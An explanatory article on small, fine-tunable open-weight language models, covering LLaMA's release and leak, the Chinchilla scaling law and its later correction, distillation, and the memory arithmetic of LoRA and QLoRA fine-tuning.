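# Small, fine-tunable language models such as LLaMA: who can experiment with them, and how they spread AI capabilities

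## What is LLaMA, and what do model size and fine-tuning mean?

LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) is a family of language models that Meta, the company behind Facebook, released in February 2023. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues; ChatGPT and other chatbots run on such models. Meta made LLaMA in four sizes, and the smaller ones needed only one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computation.

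At the time, the companies with the strongest models mostly kept them on their own servers. Outsiders could send in a question and read the answer, but they could not inspect the model or change it. With LLaMA, outsiders got a fairly strong model they could inspect, alter and run on their own machines. Such small models have since become ordinary tools of research and business. They also raise a safety problem, because a developer that releases a model loses control over who uses it and for what.

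### One model, from training to use

LLaMA-7B, the smallest of the four models, consists of about 6.7 billion numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the text a user types in. A model's size is its number of parameters.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through 32 layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Then it picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Running a trained model like this is called inference. The program stays the same, so what the model can do changes only if its weights change.

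Training sets the model's weights, which start as random values. The developer's software takes a batch of text, has the model predict each next token, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct token more likely. Meta trained LLaMA-7B on a trillion tokens in batches of four million, so its weights were adjusted about 250,000 times. The total number of arithmetic operations is called the training compute, measured in FLOPs, and it grows with both the parameter count and the amount of text. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the models, reports that training the largest one took about 21 days on 2,048 data-centre GPUs, which is more hardware than all but a few university groups could get.

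Meta trained LLaMA only on publicly available data. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, supplied 67% of it, and C4, a separately filtered dataset of web text, supplied another 15%. The rest was computer code, Wikipedia in 20 languages, books, scientific papers and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Touvron and colleagues pointed out that most rival models relied partly on data that outsiders could not obtain or that nobody had documented.

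Fine-tuning takes a model's finished weights and trains them further by the same procedure, but on a much smaller, more specialised dataset. For example, Google made its Minerva models by training several sizes of its language model PaLM on a further 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The 8B version of PaLM solved 4.1% of the problems in GSM8k, a set of school mathematics questions, and the 8B Minerva solved 16.2%.

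Many useful changes take far less text than 38.5 billion tokens. The original LLaMA-7B only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In March 2023, a Stanford team trained it to respond to requests using a modest set of worked examples, and named the resulting assistant Alpaca. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs even less computing power because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains only small matrices that are added to them.

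Memory is the other constraint. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so LLaMA-7B takes up about 13.4 gigabytes (GB). Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits. At 4 bits each, the same model needs about 3.4 GB, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Rounding the weights to fit reduces accuracy, though often not by much. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's documentation for a model it released in August 2026, reports that the smaller of two roughly 4-bit versions scored 1.0% below the full-precision model on average across 15 benchmarks. Meta took this measurement itself, on a model it had designed for such compression.

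### Why four sizes?

The four LLaMA models share one design and one mix of data. The table gives their measurements and their scores on two tests: HellaSwag, where a model picks the sensible ending to a description of an everyday scene, and GSM8k. The memory columns are calculated from the parameter counts, at two bytes and half a byte per weight. Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because some parts stay at higher precision. The rest of the table comes from Touvron and colleagues.

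| Model | Parameters | Layers | Training tokens | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | HellaSwag | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 32 | 1.0 trillion | 13 GB | 3.4 GB | 76.1% | 11.0% |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 40 | 1.0 trillion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB | 79.2% | 17.8% |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 60 | 1.4 trillion | 65 GB | 16 GB | 82.8% | 35.6% |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 80 | 1.4 trillion | 130 GB | 33 GB | 84.2% | 50.9% |

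A model family like this lets researchers develop a method on a small model and then test it on larger ones. Suppose someone has a new method for finding where a model stores a particular fact. Failed attempts on the 7B model take little computing power, so she can get the method working there and then see whether it still works on the 13B, 33B and 65B models. If it works equally well at every size, or better as the models grow, she has some reason to expect it to work on larger models that she cannot afford to run. Meta (2023) trained small models for much the same reason, because testing new approaches and checking other people's work on them takes far less computing power.

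The table also shows that a small model can't always stand in for a large one. On HellaSwag the smallest model is only eight points behind the largest, so it makes a reasonable stand-in. On GSM8k it solves one problem in nine while the largest solves half, so the 7B version would be of very little use for studying how models reason through arithmetic. The two larger models were also trained on 40% more text, so size is not the only difference between the models.

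The result that drew the most attention was that the 13B model beat GPT-3, the 175B model OpenAI had described in 2020, on most benchmarks. The 13B model also ran on a single V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, while GPT-3's weights at 16 bits would take up 350 GB, more than ten V100s can hold. The smaller model performed so well mainly because Meta trained it on unusually many tokens for its size.

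The detailed scores support the claim, though many of the margins are small. LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on five of the seven commonsense and science-question tests with figures for both models. Its lead ranged from 0.3 points on HellaSwag to 17.6 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and it trailed by about a point on the other two tests. It also led on reading comprehension, by 3.2 points on middle-school exams and 1.7 on high-school ones. Meta copied GPT-3's scores from OpenAI's paper and did not rerun the model, so small differences in set-up could account for the closest results.

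GPT-3 was also nearly three years old by then. The comparison is good evidence that a much smaller model could now reach the same level of ability, but weak evidence that small models had caught up with the best ones. LLaMA-65B was the version meant to compete with the best models. It did well on commonsense questions but scored a few points below PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

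### The release, the leak and the licences

Meta's announcement *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) described the models as a way of "further democratizing access" for researchers without large infrastructure. But researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories had to apply for access, Meta decided case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use.

This arrangement lasted a week. On 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a file that users share directly between their computers. It was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also sent takedown requests,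 and one copy on the code-hosting site GitHub went offline. Such requests can remove copies from websites but not from private machines, and Meta had no way to disable those private copies.

In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senior Republican and the chair of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their letter (US Senate, 2023), they warned of possible spam, fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations, and asked how Meta had assessed the risk before the release and what it had done to prevent abuse. They put "leak" in quotation marks because, according to the press release from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they thought Meta's vetting had been so slight that the spread of the weights could hardly count as an accident.

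On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 (with the new spelling) in sizes of 7B, 13B and 70B. The new licence, unlike the first, allowed commercial use, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission.

Llama 2 was still not strictly open source. According to BusinessLive's *OpenAI releases first open-weight AI language models* (2025), the public can download an open-weight model's trained weights, which is enough to study, run and fine-tune it, while an open-source model also comes with its full source code, training data and methods. The weights matter most for who can do what with a model, and "open-weight" covers any model whose weights people can download, whatever the licence permits.

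Llama 3 followed in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025, but by then Meta was losing its lead. BusinessLive reported that many developers had regarded the Llama models as the best open ones until early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap reasoning model while Meta struggled to deliver Llama 4. In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. But Meta turned to closed models after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Indian Express (2026).

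### What counts as small in late 2026

Meta partly returned to releasing open-weight models on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30B model for software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as managing a schedule or sorting files. According to The Business Times' *Meta releases scaled-down AI model that consumers can use at home*, Meta built it by distilling a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, which means training the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. Meta said it would also publish weights for a version of Muse Spark 1.2.

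The licence also changed. Muse Glimmer is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, commercially or not. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison, who follows open models closely, called this licence a step up from the "janky" Llama licences.

Four days later Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* reports that its licence file also specifies Apache 2.0. According to the model card, it outscores Muse Glimmer on all eight benchmarks that list a score for both, but Alibaba ran those tests itself. Alibaba also says the model runs on a laptop after quantization, though eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* adds that speed and quality will depend on the machine and the settings.

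Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model, on 20 November. Its size is harder to describe with one number than LLaMA's was. *Thinking Machines releases Inkling 2 Mini, a looped AI model for laptops* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few of them for each token. It has 26.4 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active at a time. It also runs its middle layers three times per token, which raises the computation per token to that of 5.4 billion parameters. The total parameter count still determines how much memory the model needs (about 20 GB), but it is no longer a good guide to how much computation each token takes.

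Developers have no fixed definition of a "small" model. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists an earlier model called Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters and is small only compared with the trillion-parameter model in the same family. "Runs on a single GPU" is not much more precise. OpenAI described gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two 2025 models, this way, but 120 billion weights take up 60 GB at 4 bits each, too much for a good consumer graphics card with 24 or 32 GB of memory.

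A better definition of a small model is one that fits on a consumer graphics card, which means up to about 40 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a 40B model needs about 20 GB, which leaves some room on a 24 GB card for the text being processed. By that standard, LLaMA-33B was already small in 2023, but LLaMA-65B was not. The limit has barely moved since. Muse Glimmer's layers are the same width as LLaMA-33B's, at 6,656 numbers per token, and it has eight fewer layers.

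## How can a small model match one many times larger?

A language model's ability depends on its training text as well as its parameter count. Developers can make up for a small size by training on more text, better text, or text generated by a stronger model. Most of these methods make training more expensive so that the finished model is cheaper to run.

### What training and inference cost

Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, because the program multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, with 2 used to predict the token and about 4 to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. Both formulas come from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.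 They leave out some of the work that long texts require, but the error is usually small. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in detail for six models and got totals within 10% of the training formula.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Meta trained LLaMA-13B on a trillion tokens with about 7.8 × 10²² operations, a quarter as many, and it beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. LLaMA-13B also needs fewer operations to run, at 26 billion per token compared with GPT-3's 350 billion.

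### The Chinchilla scaling law

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues advised that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Over the next two years several laboratories built models of 175 billion parameters or more and trained nearly all of them on about 300 billion tokens.

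Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind came to a different answer after training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they trained models of various sizes at each of nine fixed computing budgets. The middle sizes did best at every budget, because smaller models had too few parameters to make good use of the text and larger ones used up the budget before they had seen enough of it. As the budget grew, the best model size and the best number of tokens grew at about the same rate, so a budget ten times larger should go to a model about three times larger, trained on about three times as much text. Their results work out to roughly 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

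To test the rule, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%. The team had the resources for only this one comparison at full scale, but according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), other researchers have reproduced the rule and found that it holds up under sizable changes to the analysis.

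Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results:

> L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The 1.69 is the loss even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The middle term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the penalty for training on a limited number of tokens. Doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by about a fifth, and doubling the tokens cuts the data penalty by slightly less.

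Under the formula, a small model can match a larger one if it trains on enough extra text to make up for its larger size penalty. But if its size penalty alone is larger than both of the bigger model's penalties combined, no amount of text will be enough.

### Training past the optimum

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given training budget. Touvron and colleagues objected that it ignores the cost of running the model. A developer trains a model once, but users may run it billions of times, so it can be worth spending more on training to get a smaller model that costs less to run. They pointed out that the rule recommends 200 billion tokens for a 10B model, while their own 7B model was still improving after a trillion. LLaMA-65B was close to the rule, at about 21 tokens per parameter, while LLaMA-13B had 77 and LLaMA-7B about 150.

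Suppose a developer wants to match the performance of a 13B model trained, following the rule, on 260 billion tokens. The formula gives that model a loss of 2.10. A 3B model has a size penalty of 0.244 instead of 0.148, and needs about 1.32 trillion training tokens to make up the difference. Training it takes 2.38 × 10²² operations, 17% more than the 13B model. But it then uses 20 billion fewer operations on every token it processes for users, which offsets the extra training operations after about 177 billion tokens. A service that handles a billion tokens a day would reach that total in about six months.

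Unfortunately, this example relies on constants that turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper by reading the position and colour of each dot. When they fitted the formula again, they got different numbers:

> L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the main cause was fitting software that stopped before it found the best values. Rounding an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published version worse. The error also explains why the original paper's formula implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was best, while its other two methods gave 20 and Chinchilla itself was trained at that ratio. The corrected formula agrees with 20.

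The rule still held, but the case for very small models got weaker. The table shows what each set of constants implies for a developer who wants to replace the 13B model. The figures are calculated from the two formulas, and nobody trained these models.

| Constants | Replacement | Tokens needed | Training compute, compared with the 13B model | Tokens served before the extra cost is repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
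| Published | 3B | 1.32 trillion | 17% more | 177 billion |
| Published | 7B | 432 billion | 10% less | none |
| Corrected | 3B | 7.0 trillion | 6.2 times as much | 5.3 trillion |
| Corrected | 7B | 576 billion | 19% more | 330 billion |

With the corrected constants, halving the model's size is still worthwhile for a busy service. Cutting it to a quarter makes sense only for a model that will process trillions of tokens. A model with fewer than about 1.9 billion parameters could never match the 13B model, however long it trained.

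Both formulas come from models mostly trained on fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, but the 3B model in the third row would need more than 2,000. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested such high ratios by training 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. More text kept helping, although they took only the smallest model beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter. The gains shrank faster than a formula fitted at ordinary ratios would predict. They also found that the Chinchilla ratio is still about right for a model that will see little use.

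### Active parameters

Developers have moved steadily further beyond the Chinchilla rule. Epoch AI, the research group behind the corrected constants, reports in *Open-weight models* that the number of training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year between 2022 and August 2025. Recent models had reached about 400 tokens per active parameter, roughly 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

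LLaMA is a dense model, which means it uses all its weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Inkling 2 Mini, a small component called a router picks which blocks of weights, or experts, each token uses. The active parameters are the weights used for a given token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has about 670 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active at a time. Both compute formulas should use the active count, so DeepSeek-V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token, roughly a fifth of what GPT-3 needs, though its memory needs still depend on the total number of parameters.

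This makes Epoch AI's trend harder to interpret. In the dataset behind it, *training tokens per parameter*, DeepSeek-V3 has 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter. For Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the figures are 484 and 15.5. Some of the growth therefore comes from developers switching to mixture-of-experts designs, which raises the ratio by reducing active parameters rather than adding training data.

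But dense models were trained on more data per parameter too. LLaMA-65B was trained on 22 tokens per parameter in 2023, and Llama 3-70B on 214 a year later. The ratio was even higher for smaller models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B had 554, and *Agentic Large Language Models* gives 1,875 for Llama 3 8B.

### Distillation

A small model can also learn from a larger one. In distillation, developers call the larger model the teacher and the smaller one the student. The simplest version goes like this:

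1. The developer collects a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks.
2. The teacher generates an answer to each one, including the intermediate steps if it is a model that writes out its reasoning.
3. The developer discards the bad answers, for instance those with the wrong final result.
4. The developer fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining answers, token by token.

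A developer that can run the teacher on its own machines can also train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. A finished answer shows only the tokens the teacher picked, while the probabilities also show which other tokens would have been reasonable.

DeepSeek provided a useful test of distillation in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, according to *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026). DeepSeek used it to generate about 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned ordinary dense models on them. These models included four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5B to 32B, and an 8B Llama model, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and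 its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the 32B Qwen model beat OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller commercial reasoning model, on coding and mathematics tasks.

DeepSeek also tried training small models to reason without a teacher model, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The distilled models did better. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only build on solutions a model already finds occasionally, and a small model rarely solves hard problems by itself. The teacher's examples give it complete solutions to learn from. This comparison is better evidence for distillation than the win over o1-mini, because it compares two ways of training small models. But DeepSeek ran the comparison itself, and benchmark scores may overstate how much of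 the teacher's skill the small models learned.

The 32B student has about a twentieth of R1's parameters but needs almost as much computation per token, because it uses all 32 billion of its weights each time, while R1 uses 37 billion. The smaller size mainly saves memory, which determines whether the model fits on one graphics card. The 7B student also saves computation, needing about a fifth as much per token as R1.

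Meta used distillation at more than one stage of training Muse Glimmer. The Indian Express reports that the training data mixed synthetic and human-written text in more than 100 languages. After training the model on Muse Spark 1.2's outputs, Meta combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher rates each token, so the training corrects the student's own mistakes. In Meta's own tests, the model beat Google's 31B Gemma and Alibaba's 27B Qwen of the time. This is weaker evidence about distillation than DeepSeek's experiment, because any part of Meta's recipe could have produced the lead.

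The teacher can also be another company's model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab used data from open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase of its first Inkling model. Kimi's weights are public, but distilling a closed model without its owner's permission has led to disputes.

### Data selection, reasoning and reused layers

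The number of training tokens doesn't fully explain why LLaMA-13B did so well. With the corrected constants, the Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.01 for GPT-3 and 2.05 for LLaMA-13B, or 2.10 if Meta had trained LLaMA-13B on only GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. The extra text therefore closes about half of the gap with GPT-3, or about four-fifths with the published constants. Both sets of constants put LLaMA-13B slightly behind GPT-3, yet it beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. DeepMind fitted the formula to its own models and data, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that Meta also gained something from better data or a better design. LLaMA did include several design improvements that researchers had published or adopted since GPT-3.

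Meta put a lot of work into selecting its data. Touvron and colleagues removed duplicate lines from Common Crawl web pages, then removed non-English pages, and then pages that a simple language model scored as low quality. They also trained a classifier to distinguish pages cited on Wikipedia from random pages, and discarded pages that did not resemble the cited ones. They dropped code files with suspicious line lengths or too few letters and digits. In early experiments, adding C4, a separately filtered dataset, improved the model further.

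Meta's researchers did not measure how much each filter contributed. They suggested that having too few books and academic papers in the training data had hurt LLaMA-65B on MMLU, where it scored below Chinchilla and PaLM. Meta had only 177 GB of such text, while the rival models had trained on up to 2 TB of books. Data quality may also change the best ratio of text to parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that developers with better data should use fewer tokens per parameter.

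Another way to improve a small model's results is to use more computation on each question. The simplest method is to generate many answers and take the most common one. When Meta did this with 100 answers per problem, LLaMA-7B's score on the school mathematics test GSM8k rose from 11.0% to 18.1%. That is about what LLaMA-13B scores with a single answer, but generating 100 answers with the smaller model takes roughly 50 times as much computation.

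Reasoning training makes much better use of the extra tokens, because the model uses them to work through one solution and check it. DeepSeek showed how large the effect can be with R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reports that the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with no increase in its size. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added worked examples and further training to produce R1. For small models, distillation from a model like R1 has been the more effective way to gain this ability. Reasoning also requires more computation each time the model is used. A 7B model that writes ten times as many tokens as a 70B model needs about as much computation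 per answer.

Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini runs some of its layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding weights. The model has 24 layers in four blocks of six, and only the two middle blocks repeat. That makes 48 layer passes, as many as in a model with twice the layers. According to Constantin, the company built a version without the loops that was 7.5% cheaper to train but needed 140% more computation at run time to match the looped one. These are the company's own tests, and nobody else appears to have repeated them.

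Besides using loops, Thinking Machines removed two-thirds of the model's experts during training, then retrained the remaining model on a trillion tokens from a larger Inkling model. The company acknowledged that with looping, the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which leaves people less to read when they want to check how it reached an answer.

### Who pays for the saving?

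All of this makes small models cheap to use, but training them is still expensive. Training LLaMA-65B took 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 GPUs, or more than a million GPU-hours. LLaMA-7B took 82,432 GPU-hours. A university group with eight A100s would have needed 14 months to train it, assuming everything worked the first time.

A small model rarely matches one many times larger. Touvron and colleagues estimated that they used the 2,048 GPUs for about five months in total. The final training runs of all four models took only about a quarter of that time.

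Training small models takes more computation than it did then, because developers now train them for much longer. Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations, more than twice as many as GPT-3, although it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. Epoch AI estimates 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations for Qwen2.5-32B, about eleven times GPT-3's total and slightly more than the 3.4 × 10²⁴ it gives for DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. So DeepSeek's 32B student depended on two very large training runs, one paid for by Alibaba and the other by DeepSeek, at no charge to the people who download it.

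## What does it cost to fine-tune and run a small model?

In 2026, fine-tuning an 8B model on tens of thousands of examples can cost just a few dollars in computing, and a laptop can run the resulting model. Memory is usually the tightest limit because a GPU works efficiently only on a model that fits in its own memory. The methods that made fine-tuning cheap mostly work by reducing the GPU memory it needs.

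### How much memory does a model need?

A 7B model takes about 14 GB of memory to run at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Full fine-tuning takes about 112 GB, because the GPU must also store several numbers used to adjust each weight.

At every training step, the software works out a gradient for each weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error. Adam, one of the most popular training algorithms, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to decide how far to move it. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, counts the bytes this way:

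| What the GPU holds | Bytes per parameter | For a 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients at 16 bits | 2 | 14 GB |
| A more precise copy of the weights, at 32 bits | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's average of the gradients | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradients | 4 | 28 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

Training needs the 32-bit copy because many adjustments are too small to register in a 16-bit number.

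The next table applies the same arithmetic to other model sizes. Its last column shows the memory needed for full fine-tuning divided by 80 GB, the capacity of a large data-centre GPU, and rounded up.

| Model size | To run at 16 bits | To run at 4 bits | To fine-tune in full | 80 GB GPUs for full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | 16 GB | 1 |
| 7B | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | 112 GB | 2 |
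| 13B | 26 GB | 6.5 GB | 208 GB | 3 |
| 30B | 60 GB | 15 GB | 480 GB | 6 |
| 70B | 140 GB | 35 GB | 1,120 GB | 14 |

These figures are minimums because training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results used to compute the gradients. In *ZeRO*'s example, a 1.5B model that processed 32 passages of about a thousand tokens at once needed about 60 GB for activations alone. Recomputing most of them instead of storing them cut this to about 8 GB but required a third more computation.

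Memory estimates also vary with which copies a developer keeps during training. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) estimates that full fine-tuning of LLaMA-65B takes more than 780 GB, or 12 bytes per parameter. At 16 bytes per parameter, it would take 1,040 GB. Both figures were far more than a single GPU could hold.

### How Stanford made Alpaca for under $600

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA-7B in full. They reported spending less than $500 on training examples and less than $100 on computing.

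The team began with 175 examples written by people, then paid to use text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, to generate more. *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (Willison, 2023) reprinted the prompt, which included three of the 175 examples and a request for a list of 20 varied tasks with responses. Repeating this gave the team 52,000 examples in a 21.7-megabyte file, or very roughly 5.4 million tokens. This was a simple form of distillation, with OpenAI's model as the teacher.

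Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B took three hours on eight 80 GB A100s, or 24 GPU-hours. Meta had used 82,432 GPU-hours to train the original model.

Five of the student authors then compared Alpaca's responses with text-davinci-003's on everyday requests, such as writing emails and social media posts, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, its true win rate could easily be seven percentage points higher or lower. The judges had also built the model, and they looked only at single replies, not conversations. The team called the evaluation preliminary and noted that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced in 1974. Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples had taught a 7B model to respond in the style of a much larger one, but it could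 not supply all the facts the smaller model lacked.

The team also put a demo online, with a filter for harmful content and a hidden statistical mark in the output so that others could identify text from Alpaca. They soon took it down, citing the cost of hosting and "the inadequacies of our content filters". They had restricted Alpaca to academic research from the start because LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to develop competitors, and the team had not built adequate safety measures. But the examples and the training recipe were public, so anyone with LLaMA's weights could repeat the work.

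### How LoRA cuts the number of trained weights

LoRA makes most of the 112 GB unnecessary. A model's weights sit mainly in large grids called matrices, and many of those in LLaMA-7B have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights each. Full fine-tuning can change every weight independently. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, suspected that the useful changes follow a small number of patterns, so a much smaller set of numbers could describe them. They left each original matrix W as it was and added the product of two narrow ones:

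> W′ = W + BA

For LLaMA-7B, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is called the rank. The product of B and A is a full 4,096 by 4,096 grid, but only the numbers in B and A are trained. At rank 8, B and A have 32,768 numbers each, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

A common set-up applies LoRA to two matrices in the part of each layer that relates each token to earlier ones. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, so this means training 2 × 32 × 65,536, or about 4.2 million, parameters, which is 0.06% of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, their weights, gradients and Adam averages take up only 67 MB. The GPU still has to hold the 13.4 GB of original weights and the activations.

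B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from the unaltered model. After training, the developer can add BA to W permanently, and the model runs exactly as fast as before. Or she can keep B and A in a separate file, called an adapter, and load it when she needs it. The LLaMA-7B adapter above would take about 8 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3 with LoRA took 350 GB of memory instead of 1.2 terabytes, and that each adapter took up 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred customised versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 GB with adapters, instead of 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

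The LoRA rank often matters little. *LLaMA-Adapter* (2023) compares Alpaca models trained with LoRA at ranks 2, 4, 8 and 16. Their average scores on four benchmarks ranged only from 50.7 to 50.9, and their training times from 1.48 to 1.5 hours.

### What QLoRA adds, and what rounding loses

Once LoRA has dealt with the gradients and averages, the unaltered weights are the next large item. QLoRA stores them at 4 bits while it trains the adapter at 16. Dettmers and colleagues did the rounding as follows:

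1. The software divides the weights into blocks of 64 and finds the largest value in each block, ignoring minus signs.
2. It divides every weight in the block by that value, so that all of them lie between −1 and 1.
3. It replaces each weight with the nearest of 16 fixed values. Recording which of the 16 it chose takes 4 bits.
4. When the GPU needs the weights for a calculation, it looks up the fixed values and multiplies them by the block's largest value to get approximate 16-bit weights.

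The blocks limit the damage from unusually large weights. If the software scaled a whole matrix by its largest weight, most of the other weights might share two or three of the 16 values. Dettmers and colleagues also placed the fixed values closer together near zero, where most weights lie, and compressed the stored block maximums. The GPU converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying them, so this method saves memory but not arithmetic.

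With these changes, fine-tuning LLaMA-65B took less than 48 GB of memory, which fits on one professional GPU. The team trained a chatbot from it, Guanaco-65B, in 24 hours. They trained the 33B version in under 12 hours on a consumer card with 24 GB. *FinLoRA* (2024), a study of financial language models, reports a similar memory saving on a smaller model. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B with LoRA took 31 GB with the model at 16 bits, 11 GB at 8 bits and 8 GB at 4 bits.

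The 4-bit models hardly lost any accuracy. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned all four LLaMA sizes on two datasets and tested them on MMLU, where they averaged 53.1% with 4-bit storage and 53.0% with 16-bit storage. The team used LoRA for both, because fully fine-tuning the larger models would have needed more than one server. They compared QLoRA with full fine-tuning only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and those results were also about equal.

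A model's performance depends on how the software rounds as well as how many bits it keeps. In the team's tests on models of up to 13 billion parameters, perplexity averaged 27.4 with their unevenly spaced values and 34.3 with ordinary 4-bit integers. Lower perplexity means a model predicts text better. Below 4 bits, accuracy can fall quickly. In *QA-LoRA* (2023), which tests a related method, one of the larger LLaMA models averaged 58.1% at 4 bits, 56.8% at 3 bits and 47.0% at 2 bits. Developers have therefore mostly settled on about 4 bits. Meta did so with Muse Glimmer, cutting its memory needs from over 55 GB to under 20 GB, according to The Indian Express.

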